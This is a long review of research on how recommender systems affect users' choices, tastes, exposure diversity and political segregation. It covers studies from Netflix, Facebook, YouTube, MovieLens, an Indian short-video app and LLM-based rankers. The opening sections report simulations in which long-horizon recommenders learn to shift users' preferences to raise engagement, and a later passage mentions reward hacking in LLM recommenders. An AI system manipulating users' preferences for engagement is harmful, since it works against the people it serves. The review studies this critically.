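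To learn how preferences change, Carroll and colleagues first trained a neural network on past slates and picks to estimate a user's current preferences. Real preferences are not recorded, so they scored the network on how well its estimates predicted the next pick, which requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. They then used the model to simulate future rounds. In each round, the model estimates the user's preferences, the proposed recommender offers a slate, the model simulates a pick, and the pick joins the history for the next round.

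The next problem is to decide which changes are bad. People's tastes change all the time, so a rule against any change would be absurd. Carroll and colleagues instead name a few "safe shifts" that they consider fairly harmless and flag large departures from them. One is no shift at all, with the user keeping their initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, which they define as the change that would occur if the user got random recommendations. The distance from a safe shift is

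$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right]$$

This measure scores the same items twice, once with the preferences the user has ended up with and once with the safe preferences. If the tennis fan has come to love political quarrels but would otherwise have found those posts tedious, the first score is high, the second is low, and the distance between them is large.

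They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up:

| Total engagement with the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences the user ended up with | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, with items that had slightly negative value under the users' initial preferences. It drove most users' preferences to a single point. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Its distance from the initial preferences was 3.72, about half the long-horizon recommender's 7.57.

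The last column shows a recommender that was also rewarded for choosing items the user would have liked under the safe preferences. It did far better on both safe measures. Its engagement was 5.28, which is 30% below 7.49, though the paper describes it as only slightly lower. Kuaishou rolled out its retention system for gains of under one percent, so a company seems unlikely to accept a loss that large voluntarily.

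These results used the simulated users' true dynamics. When Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders with the learned model instead, the penalized system still scored higher than the unpenalized one. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalized system's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such a model would detect the problem but underestimate its severity.

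Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the "natural" baseline. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender that gave him that taste would help him, yet the distance measure would count the change as a departure from that baseline. They argue that a system can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning which preferences people want to have. They admit that a recommender might then influence those wishes too.

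### Looking for the effect in real people

The main objection to all of these experiments is that the users are simulated. The researchers wrote the rule by which content changes people, then showed that a recommender could exploit those changes or speed them up. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. They made the simulated users' choices less random around certain preferences, so that the system would be rewarded for moving users toward them. Such experiments can show that the argument is coherent and that ordinary training methods can find the strategy. They can't measure the real value of the quantity set to 0.2 in the worked example, and a great deal depends on that value.

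More lifelike simulations have the same problem. *SimUSER* (2025) replaced hand-written users with 50 language-model agents and showed them only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, the agents tended to rate those genres higher. But language models learn from text by and about people, including text about how people come to like what is familiar, so the agents may be repeating a known finding.

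Groff asked for evidence about real users in April 2021, and nobody who replied had a direct test. One person pointed to a paper in which Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. That suggests some planning ahead, though the commenter couldn't tell whether a myopic method would have done as well. Another recommended a video about YouTube and radicalization. A third argued that news channels plainly change people, so algorithms that steer people to news channels must too. Groff replied that this evidence was mostly anecdotal and that a channel might supply information, true or false, without changing what anyone wants.

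A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation, which is that algorithms show extreme content because it gets clicks immediately. An algorithm could then make people more extreme without gaining anything from the change. To separate the two explanations, reallyeli suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item that is likely to get a click and one that is less likely to get a click but polarizes the people who do click. This is roughly the choice between neutral and outrage content in the worked example. Groff proposed letting one group use a recommender and keeping another group off it, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable, though he expected to find no effect.

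Two years later, Stray and colleagues reported that researchers had found each link in the loop from engagement to recommendations to beliefs and back to engagement in at least some setting, though the effects were usually small. The only study they knew of that covered the whole loop for a recommender was a DeepMind simulation. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, which is much more cautious than the passage in *Human Compatible*.

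*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the closest recent test on real users. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform campaigned against late-night scrolling. It had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to bed, and between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted these videos in the rankings for a random tenth of its users. Each user's boost ended once one of the videos appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

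Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended, and the feeds kept giving more weight to related celebrity content. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content. The campaign produced new data about what they liked, and the recommender adjusted.

So a brief change in exposure can alter both a real feed and real behavior for weeks, without anyone intending it and contrary to the campaign's stated purpose. It is less clear whether the change altered anyone's preferences. The researchers' interpretation is that these users had liked celebrity videos all along. But a user who acquired the taste that week would leave much the same viewing record, and the platform's logs don't separately measure what people wanted. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*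 (2025) describes a randomized experiment that Netflix ran with about a million users in each of eight groups, but the experiment was designed to measure how recommendations affect what people choose.

A direct test of Russell's claim would randomly assign people to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then offer both groups the same unpersonalized set of items and compare what they pick. Platforms have the systems and the users to do this, but no such result appears to have been published.

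## What recommendations do to choices and tastes

Researchers have not tested Russell's claim directly, but they have measured how much less people watch when recommendations get worse. A few have also measured what users believed about the items or whether their preferences changed.

### How much viewing depends on personalization

Netflix offers American subscribers about 7,000 films and shows, and its homepage arranges them differently for each person. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix chose recommendations more crudely. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

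| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Matrix factorization, the kind of method Netflix used around 2015 | −4% |

Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. By this measure, about five-sixths of viewing would remain if recommendations were random, because subscribers could still search for a title or continue a series from the "continue watching" row, which the simulation didn't change. A decade of better algorithms accounts for about 4% of engagement, and perhaps less, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version of the older method. But they think the estimated losses are probably too low, since subscribers would lose trust in a homepage that kept recommending things they didn't want.

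All three figures come from simulations. In the researchers' model, a subscriber watches either one title or nothing each day. A title's appeal depends on how well it matches the subscriber's preferences, plus a bonus if the homepage recommends it, plus chance. The researchers fitted this model to 35 days of viewing by about two million Americans in early 2025. To estimate the bonus, they needed similar subscribers who saw different recommendations. Netflix's software creates such differences by recommending some titles at random to collect data on who likes them. The researchers assumed that once they accounted for all the information the software had about a subscriber, the remaining differences in recommendations were effectively random.

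The study used its randomized experiment only to check the model. For five weeks, Netflix made some categories of title more visible and others less visible to each of eight groups of users. When a title becomes less visible, some of its viewers switch to another title and some watch nothing. The model's predictions of these shifts had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts, which is good evidence that it can handle modest changes in visibility. No subscriber in the study had a completely random homepage, which would be a much bigger change.

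The researchers also asked why people are so much more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them. Suppose an average subscriber who doesn't get the recommendation has a 0.1% chance of watching a certain film that day, while a subscriber who does get it has a 3.1% chance. The study's percentages would divide that gap of 3 points like this:

| Part of the gap | Share | Points | What it measures |
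|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 51.3% | 1.54 | The people Netflix picks were more likely to watch the film anyway |
| Exposure | 6.8% | 0.20 | A recommendation would make even an average subscriber more likely to watch |
| Targeting | 41.9% | 1.26 | A recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix picks |

So about half the gap would exist without any recommendation. The recommendation accounts for the other half, raising the chance for the people Netflix picked from 1.64% to 3.1%. If a company credited its recommender with every recommended title people watched, it would count a lot of viewing that would have happened anyway.

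The large share for targeting depends partly on how the researchers built the model. They gave each title the same bonus for every subscriber, and in a model like this the same bonus has more effect on someone who is already tempted. They did not let some people respond more strongly to recommendations than others, and they warn readers about this.

The study can't show whether tastes change, because its model infers a subscriber's preferences from their viewing history, which could reflect a new taste or an existing one that hadn't shown up before. Economists have long tried to separate the two, but the Netflix researchers didn't need to, because either helps predict what the subscriber will watch next.

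### Switching off personalization in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that did with real users what Netflix only simulated. It ran on a short-video and image-sharing app in India, similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop to conceal its identity. From February 2023, the app gave 2 million users posts drawn at random from everything available in their language, while another 6 million kept the personalized feed. Users had accepted such experiments in the app's terms of service and didn't know they were in one, so the results don't depend on who volunteers for research.

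Kalra was mainly interested in toxic posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority. She used Google software to score how abusive each post's text was. Her main results cover the first month and 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

| Outcome in the first month | Effect of the random feed |
|---|---|
| Time on the app | −35% |
| Posts viewed | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
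| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | +18% |

Users with a personalized feed spent close to seven hours on the app that month, and the random feed cut this by about two and a half hours. The drop looks much larger than the 16% in the Netflix simulation, but the two studies measured different things. A TikTok-like app also gives people little to do except view the next post, which may contribute to the difference.

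The last row is the most interesting for understanding taste. Kalra illustrates it with a user who would normally see five toxic posts in a day and share two of them. With a random feed, the user sees two and shares one. The user shares fewer toxic posts, but shares half of those they see instead of 40%.

During a month with fewer toxic posts in their feeds, users shared a larger fraction of the ones they saw, as if they still wanted to pass on a certain amount and had less to choose from. If the personalized feed had been creating their taste for these posts, the month should have weakened it and the fraction should have fallen. Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes largely determine what they share.

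The pattern differed between users. The fifth of users who had seen the most toxic content beforehand now saw 49% less of it, and viewed 23% fewer posts of every kind. The fifth who had seen the least went from seeing about 10 toxic posts a month to 13, because a random feed is more toxic than the one they had been getting. They didn't share more toxic posts, though.

Kalra also estimated how strongly the feed influences sharing. In her model,

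$$s = q^{\theta} \, p^{\,1-\theta}$$

where $s$ is the toxic fraction of what a user shares, $q$ is the toxic fraction of the feed, and $p$ is the user's own taste for toxic content. If $\theta$ were 1, people would simply share in proportion to what they saw. If it were 0, the feed would make no difference. Her estimate is 0.16, which means that a 1% cut in the toxic fraction of the feed lowers the toxic fraction of shares by 0.16%. Halving the first would lower the second by only about 10%.

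This number isn't evidence that tastes are fixed, because Kalra built that assumption into the model, taking each user's taste from what they had shared before the experiment and holding it constant. In the model, the feed can influence users only by changing what they think is acceptable to share. The evidence independent of the model is the higher rate of sharing and a survey of more than 8,000 users, which found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. The survey was large enough to rule out differences of five percentage points.

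The experiment ran until the end of the year, but Kalra has so far analyzed only the first month of behavior. She names this as a limitation, since a month is a short time in which to lose a taste. The average user had joined in 2022, so the personalized feed had had time to shape the "existing" tastes that she measured in December of that year. Removing the feed tests whether those tastes fade quickly, but even if they don't, the feed could still have helped to form them.

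The change in exposure was also small. The average user saw about five fewer toxic posts in a month, out of roughly 250 posts. Users who saw more toxic posts than before are the better test of whether exposure creates a taste for them, but they saw only three extra. The survey is more informative about slow effects because interviewers reached users after the experiment ended. But its questions covered broad attitudes, such as views on redistribution and on other social groups, and a user's appetite for abusive posts could change without affecting their answers.

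### Recommendations as information

A recommendation can remind someone that a film exists, and it can also lead them to expect that they would like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on MovieLens, a free, noncommercial site where people rate films and get recommendations. MovieLens doesn't stream films, so it gains nothing by steering users toward particular ones.

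For each of 1,006 users, the researchers listed the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down the list three films at a time and randomly put one film from each trio into each of three groups. MovieLens could recommend films from the first group as "top picks", with their predicted ratings. Films from the second group appeared only in a survey, which showed each film's poster and asked how much the user expected to like it. The third group was for comparison. Because the films in each trio had similar predicted ratings, the three groups suited the user equally well.

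Over about six months, users watched roughly 1.2% of the comparison films, 1.4% of the films shown to them only in the survey, and 3.2% of the recommended ones. Being reminded of a film therefore had little effect, and a recommendation had much more. These figures come from the stricter of two ways of counting viewings. If every new rating counts as a viewing, the survey looks more influential, adding 1.1 percentage points, and a recommendation adds another 1.3. But some of those ratings may be for films that users had seen long before.

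The researchers also asked users about the same films twice, recording the rating they expected to give and how sure they were of it. On average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on either answer, but it did have an effect when users started out unsure. For users at the top of the uncertainty scale, a recommendation shrank the gap between their expected rating and the site's prediction by about 0.05 points out of five, compared with a similar film that the site hadn't recommended.

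That is tiny compared with the effect on viewing. But the measurement probably misses the largest changes, because the second survey could only cover films the user still hadn't watched, which excluded cases where the recommendation had fully convinced someone. Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%. Users who opened the page moved closer to the site's prediction, but they had chosen to open it, so the page may not have caused all of that change.

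A recommendation can change what people choose by changing what they believe about an item, without changing their tastes. For example, a tennis fan might learn from a recommendation that a film about a chess prodigy is better than its poster suggests, and watch it. The fan still wants an enjoyable film, and now knows of one more.

Aridor and colleagues found that users were more certain about films that resembled ones they had already watched, and more likely to watch films they felt certain about. A person's beliefs about films could therefore narrow the range they watch, even if their tastes stay the same. Seeing a recommendation without acting on it didn't make users more certain about similar films.

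### How a predicted rating affects the user's own

A prediction can also influence how people judge something they have just watched. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* In two of them, participants rated a television program immediately after watching it. They also saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers could set it high or low.

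Participants who saw a higher prediction gave a higher rating. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from a number they have been given and don't move far enough away from it. The effect was proportional to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction. It also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so to some extent they were treating the prediction as information. A version of the work from two years earlier, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), reports similar results for jokes. It also describes an older study in which people re-rated films they had seen. Their ratings were consistent when they saw no prediction, but moved up or down when they saw one that was a point too high or too low.

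It is hard to say whether this counts as a change in preference. Someone who gives a program four stars instead of three may have enjoyed it more, or may have deferred to the number on the screen. The experiments didn't test whether that person would be more likely to choose the next episode. Later work comes a little closer to measuring a real choice. *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk summary from the Dutch management institute ERIM, reports that displayed recommendations also influence how much people are willing to pay for an item. But people might be willing to pay more simply because they believe the item is better.

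Anchoring also affects the recommender, because the ratings go back into it as data. Suppose the tennis fan would have given a film three stars, but sees a predicted rating of four and gives it three and a half. The recorded error is half a star instead of a whole one, so the system looks more accurate than it is, and it then learns from an inflated rating. The fan has become slightly more predictable, much as Russell feared, although nothing in the system was optimizing for that result.

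*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that once users had rated items after seeing predicted scores, it was very difficult to remove the resulting bias from their ratings, probably because the bias varies so much between users and items. Some ways of displaying the predictions reduced the bias when users gave their ratings. Feeds such as TikTok's learn mostly from what people watch and tap rather than from ratings, so these findings apply best to sites that show a predicted score.

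### When the recommender changes its mind about the user

The campaign in China that was meant to reduce late-night scrolling but increased it raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, even though the platform had barely changed the feed. An average user gets about 400 videos a day, and the boost could add only one sleep reminder. Only about 18% of the users eligible for the boost got a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

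Luo and colleagues tried to work out whether users had developed a taste for celebrities or the recommender had changed its estimate of what they liked. They split the number of videos that users played in each category into two factors:

$$\text{played} = \text{recommended} \times \text{fraction of recommended videos played}$$

The platform controls the first factor and the user mostly controls the second. The second factor rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content. If the reminders had made people more interested in celebrities, it should have risen most for celebrity videos and for categories popular with the same audience. The mix of recommendations, however, did shift toward categories that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds, while most other categories lost share. This suggests that the recommender had learned something from the campaign and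 was also choosing better videos within each category.

The evidence for this explanation isn't conclusive. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the feed rose by 3.9%, while the share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6%. Extra late-night use could also have altered the feeds directly, because the software takes the time of day into account. The researchers can't fully rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the app in general, but they consider it unlikely because viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, stayed the same.

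Even if they are right, a company that tracked its users' tastes through their embeddings would have seen a shift in thousands of people whose tastes may not have changed.

### What counts as a change in taste

There is strong evidence that recommendations change behavior. Randomized experiments on TipTop, on MovieLens and in the Chinese campaign showed that changing recommendations changes what people watch or how long they watch. The Netflix model adds a plausible estimate of how much a good recommender is worth to a company. The evidence that recommendations change beliefs about items is weaker but still convincing. It comes from the MovieLens users who were unsure at first, and probably from the anchoring experiments, where people gave more weight to a system they thought was reliable.

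No study here shows that people wanted something different when offered the same choices elsewhere. The evidence on anchoring comes closest, but a rating given minutes after a program, with the prediction still in mind, is weak evidence of what someone will want next week. TipTop's heaviest viewers of toxic content provide a rough test. When the app stopped showing them what they were used to, many reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra didn't observe what they watched there, but she thinks they probably looked for the same kind of posts.

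## Whether personalization narrows what people see

The most familiar complaint about recommenders concerns what people see rather than what they like. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalization was closing people off from whatever they didn't already like or believe. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (Messing, 2023) notes that his targets included Google Search and Facebook's feed, which he thought were filtering out search results and friends' posts from the other side of politics. *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity* (Nguyen, 2014) describes a broader complaint, that recommenders trap people in increasingly similar content.

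The complaint that personalization narrows what people see combines three claims, and some could be true without the others. Personalization might reduce the variety of what a person sees, it might hide opinions the person disagrees with, and either effect might grow over time. For example, a tennis fan's homepage could fill up with tennis without hiding any political opinions, and a feed of only political argument could still include plenty from both sides.

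Researchers also define "filter bubble" differently. Pappalardo and colleagues define it as content that conforms to a person's own preferences or beliefs, so any recommender that successfully matches preferences creates one. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) describes filter bubbles as "devoid of attitude-challenging content", which hardly any real feed would be. Two researchers could therefore agree on what a feed contains and still disagree about whether it is a filter bubble.

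### Variety in music, podcasts and films

The evidence that personalization reduces variety is strongest for audio. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) measured how similar the songs in each user's listening were. Listening through recommendations was associated with less diversity, and users whose listening became more diverse over time also came to rely less on recommendations. These are correlations, and people who want more of the same may use recommendations more. The paper also reports a randomized experiment in which recommendations worked better for users whose listening was already less diverse.

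Another Spotify experiment, on podcasts, gives better causal evidence. One group got podcast recommendations based on their music history, while the other got the most popular podcasts among people of similar demographics. Personalization led people to stream more podcasts. It made each person's listening less diverse but made listening across all users more diverse.

Personalization can narrow what each person sees while widening what the audience sees as a whole, so researchers can reach opposite results depending on which they measure. If a service recommends the same ten podcasts to 100 people, each person sees ten and so does the whole audience. If it instead chooses five for each person individually, each person sees half as many, but the audience as a whole could see up to 500.

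Whether personalization narrows what people hear also depends on what it is compared with. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's music streaming with the programming of popular French radio stations. The stations tended to repeat songs more than listeners did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists. The study also found that algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists could have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of listener.

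A recent Netflix experiment compared a personalized system with a slightly better one. From February to April 2025, Netflix kept a control group on a frozen version of its recommender for 60 days, while a treatment group got every improvement its engineers released. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report the results for 8.56 million subscribers. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

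$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2$$

where $s_j$ is title $j$'s share of all recommendations, or of all plays. If two titles split everything equally, the index is 0.5, and if ten do, it is 0.1.

The improvements cut the concentration of recommendations by 5.7% and of plays by 1.2%. Viewing moved away from the most-played 5% of titles and toward moderately popular ones, with almost no change for the less popular half of the catalog. The researchers suggest that a recommender with weak evidence about someone's taste recommends hits, and that as it gets better at using limited data, it can recommend moderately popular titles to the people who would like them. The least popular titles still have too little data and too small an audience to benefit.

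With better personalization, the average Netflix subscriber played 1.2% more distinct titles and watched for 0.37% longer. This counts against the idea that better personalization always reduces variety, although the extra titles could have been more of the same genre. The researchers all worked for Netflix, and they didn't compare personalized recommendations with unpersonalized ones. The podcast experiment did, and it found that personalization narrowed each person's range. Pariser was therefore right about variety on at least one service, but improving an already personalized system can increase it.

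### Friends, follows and ranking

The political claim is harder to test, because a feed can be one-sided before any software ranks it. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic tried to separate the causes using the records of 10.1 million American Facebook users who stated their politics in their profiles. Between July 2014 and January 2015, they tracked links to "hard" news, such as national politics and world affairs. They called a story cross-cutting if the people who shared it were mostly on the other side.

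| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if news came from random users | about 45% | about 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of what friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction due to ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Reduction due to users' choice of what to click | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows show relative differences. For example, ranking made a cross-cutting story 8% less likely than a like-minded one to reach a liberal's feed. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015) reports that, averaged over users, cross-cutting stories made up 29.5% of what friends posted, 28.5% of what appeared in the feed and 24.9% of what people clicked.

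Friends made the largest difference, especially for liberals. Bakshy and colleagues also concluded that people's own choices limited exposure more than the algorithm did. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals ranking had slightly more effect than clicking. Choice and algorithm are also hard to separate, because Facebook's software suggests friends and so helped build the networks that the study treated as given. Messing, who like his co-authors worked at Facebook at the time, later acknowledged that the study had ignored this.

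The sample was also unusual. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) reports that only 25% of active American adults on Facebook stated an identifiable ideology, and that these people used the site more than others did. People with weaker political views may well see more from the other side, and preliminary results pointed that way even within the sample.

Users also choose which sources to follow before ranking begins. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the lists of pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, then sampled those sources and gathered 193 million of their posts from 2012 to 2023. About 18% of what these sources posted was political. The amount and leaning of this political content differed by users' age, gender and race, with people over 55 getting much more of it than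 those under 25. So people's follows already gave them very different supplies of political content. But followed sources like these made up only 30–40% of feed views in 2021–2022, by Meta's count.

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the 2015 analysis on a much larger scale, using aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They found that ideological segregation was high and rose from the news people could have seen, to the news that appeared in their feeds, to the news they engaged with. They also found that a large part of the news had an exclusively conservative audience, and that this part contained most of the misinformation.

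Messing objects to treating the rise in segregation from the first step to the second as evidence of a filter bubble, because the rise appears only when the researchers count by website. When they count by individual story, segregation is about the same before and after ranking.

Segregation measured by website can rise even when nobody's news becomes more one-sided. The segregation index is the average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives see, minus the same average for what liberals see. It runs from 0, when both groups see the same things, to 1, when they share nothing. Suppose half of the links available to liberals go to a liberal news site and half go to YouTube clips that only liberals see, while conservatives' links are split evenly between a conservative news site and YouTube clips that only conservatives see. Counted by story, segregation is already 1. Counted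 by website, YouTube's audience is half conservative, so the index is only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If ranking then removes all the YouTube links, the website index rises to 1, while the story index stays at 1.

Messing has a stake in this dispute, since his 2015 study found only a small effect of ranking. But the story-level figures he relies on come from González-Bailón and colleagues, who also warn that counting by website probably understates segregation. Ranking's average effect was zero, but it slightly increased segregation for posts from friends and pages and reduced it for posts from groups.

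The chronological-feed experiment in the same election season provides a causal test. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed proportionally more from both like-minded and cross-cutting sources and less from moderate and mixed ones, so it did not hide opposing sources. Messing notes that, for political content alone, the algorithmic feed showed people less from like-minded sources.

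In the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online, using search engines and social networks was associated with greater ideological distance between individuals, but also with more exposure to each person's less preferred side. People in the sample did most of their news reading by going directly to the homepages of their favorite outlets.

Facebook's ranking hides little opposing opinion. American users do see one-sided news there, but mostly because of whom they know and what they follow.

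### Whether the range keeps shrinking

The range of what people see keeps shrinking only if narrower viewing leads to narrower recommendations, which then lead to still narrower viewing. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues studied years of records from the film-rating site MovieLens, measuring how similar films were by the tags users had given them. They found that the recommended films became slightly more alike over time. But users who watched what the site recommended narrowed their viewing less than those who didn't, and they gave the films they watched higher ratings.

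People who take recommendations may be more adventurous anyway, so this doesn't prove that recommendations broadened anyone's viewing. It does suggest that some narrowing happens without them. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2020) reproduces the pattern in a simulation where users left to themselves watch increasingly similar items. Recommendations counteract this for each person but make different people's viewing more alike. Spotify's podcast experiment showed the opposite of that second effect, but its comparison group got a list of popular shows instead of choosing entirely for themselves.

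In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024), Yu, Haroon and colleagues intervened directly in the loop between what people watch and what YouTube recommends. Between November 2022 and January 2023, they had frequent YouTube users install a browser extension and analyzed data from 1,188 of them. After a week of observation, the extension played news videos in a background tab for one group, one every ten minutes for two weeks. The videos came from reliable and politically balanced channels, and YouTube treated them as part of the person's watch history. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section, and a third group saw no change.

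The background videos raised the share of news in recommendations from 7.9% to 16.4%, and the share of news in what people watched from 4.5% to 18.7%. The banner had no detectable effect on viewing. In the week after the extension stopped playing videos, news still made up 19% of recommendations and 8.7% of what people watched.

Before the intervention, news already made up a larger share of the videos YouTube recommended than of the videos people chose to watch, so YouTube wasn't withholding news from people who were eager for it. But when it recommended more news, people watched a good deal more. YouTube may therefore have underestimated how much news they would accept, just as a feed can wrongly exclude chess from the tennis fan's recommendations.

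At the start, recommendations also leaned toward each user's politics, more so for conservatives than for liberals. The balanced news videos moved recommendations toward the center for every group.

Yu and colleagues then estimated how recommendations and viewing affected each other from one day to the next. A 1% rise in the news share of recommendations led to a 0.16% rise in the news share of viewing, while a 1% rise in the news share of viewing led to only a 0.02% rise in the news share of recommendations. At those rates, the effect of a day of unusual viewing on the feed would fade rather than grow. Daily estimates may miss slower learning, though, since news recommendations stayed high for a week. The evidence fits a feed that adapts to its user and then mostly stays the same better than one that narrows indefinitely.

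### When a language model does the choosing

Many of these findings describe systems that companies have since replaced. The 2015 Facebook study predates the company's 2018 reorganization of its feed. According to Messing, by 2020 liberals saw far more cross-cutting news than in that study, and conservatives saw less. X announced in October 2025 that it would move its ranking to Grok, as Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) note in *Polarization by Default*.

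Pagan, Barrie and colleagues tested which posts chat models favor. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 100 posts at a time from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten, under six sets of instructions. The models had no information about the reader, so any slant came from the models themselves. They favored polarized posts in almost every test. Even when the instruction was just "Rank these posts", the chosen posts scored about 0.21 higher than the pool on a polarization scale from 0 to 1.

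*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users who had stated their politics in a survey. Centrists wrote a smaller share of the posts the models chose than of those they passed over, by 4.9 percentage points. The share was 3.8 points larger for people on the left and 2.6 points larger for people on the right. The models were given only the text, and they tended to choose long, negative posts about the news, which helps to explain the gap.

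These tests are closer to Attie, a Bluesky tool in which users describe the feed they want and Claude builds it, than to X. They provide little evidence about X because its software predicts likes and replies instead of following a written instruction.

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi et al., 2026) tested personalization by having three language models reorder the 30 videos in YouTube's sidebar to suit individual users' real viewing histories. Most of the analysis covered right-leaning histories. In YouTube's own order, a like-minded video had a 50% chance of ranking above another video. The language models raised that chance to between 59% and 71%, and the top ten became less politically diverse.

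A simple method that ranked videos by their similarity to the history produced about the same result, 69%, so the narrowing seems to come from matching people closely to their past rather than from the particular software used. When the researchers added an instruction to broaden the range of views, diversity returned to roughly YouTube's level, and the ranking still suited the history at least as well as YouTube's did.

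Generative recommenders, such as Kuaishou's OneRec, may behave differently from older systems. Yang, Sun and colleagues' *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) tested two generative and two older systems over 15 rounds of recommending and retraining, using language-model agents as shoppers. The generative systems generally kept each agent's range wider. But no real person took part, and the result may depend on how the systems are trained. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) finds that one common reward, based on what similar users liked, can push a language model toward recommending the same few items to everyone. Correcting the part of the reward that is the same for all users broadened the selection.

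AI search engines also change what people see, but the differences found so far are more between systems than between users. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI search tools drew less on popular websites than ordinary Google Search did, and gave less consistent results when someone repeated a query. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, asking ChatGPT the same thing again changed its picks about as much as switching to Google's AI Overviews did. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares the sources that five search systems cite and doesn't measure personalization. Two people can now get different answers to the same question by chance, so a researcher looking for a filter bubble in these systems would have to repeat each question many times for each user and count only the differences between users that are larger than the differences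 between repeats.

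## Whether YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers

In March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century." She reported that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton videos led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that YouTube typically recommended videos that matched a viewer's political bias, often with more extreme views. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats Tufekci's article as one of the clearest statements of the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers.

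YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers only if YouTube recommends extreme videos, people reach those videos by following the recommendations, and the videos change their opinions. Researchers use the term "radicalization pathway," or more loosely "rabbit hole," for a sequence of recommendations that leads from moderate to extreme content. In a filter bubble, by contrast, recommendations can stay equally partisan for years.

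### The first audits

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for people who had moved toward extreme content. It sorted political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose group of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discussed controversial subjects like race and IQ. The Alt-lite entertained white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the Alt-right promoted them openly.

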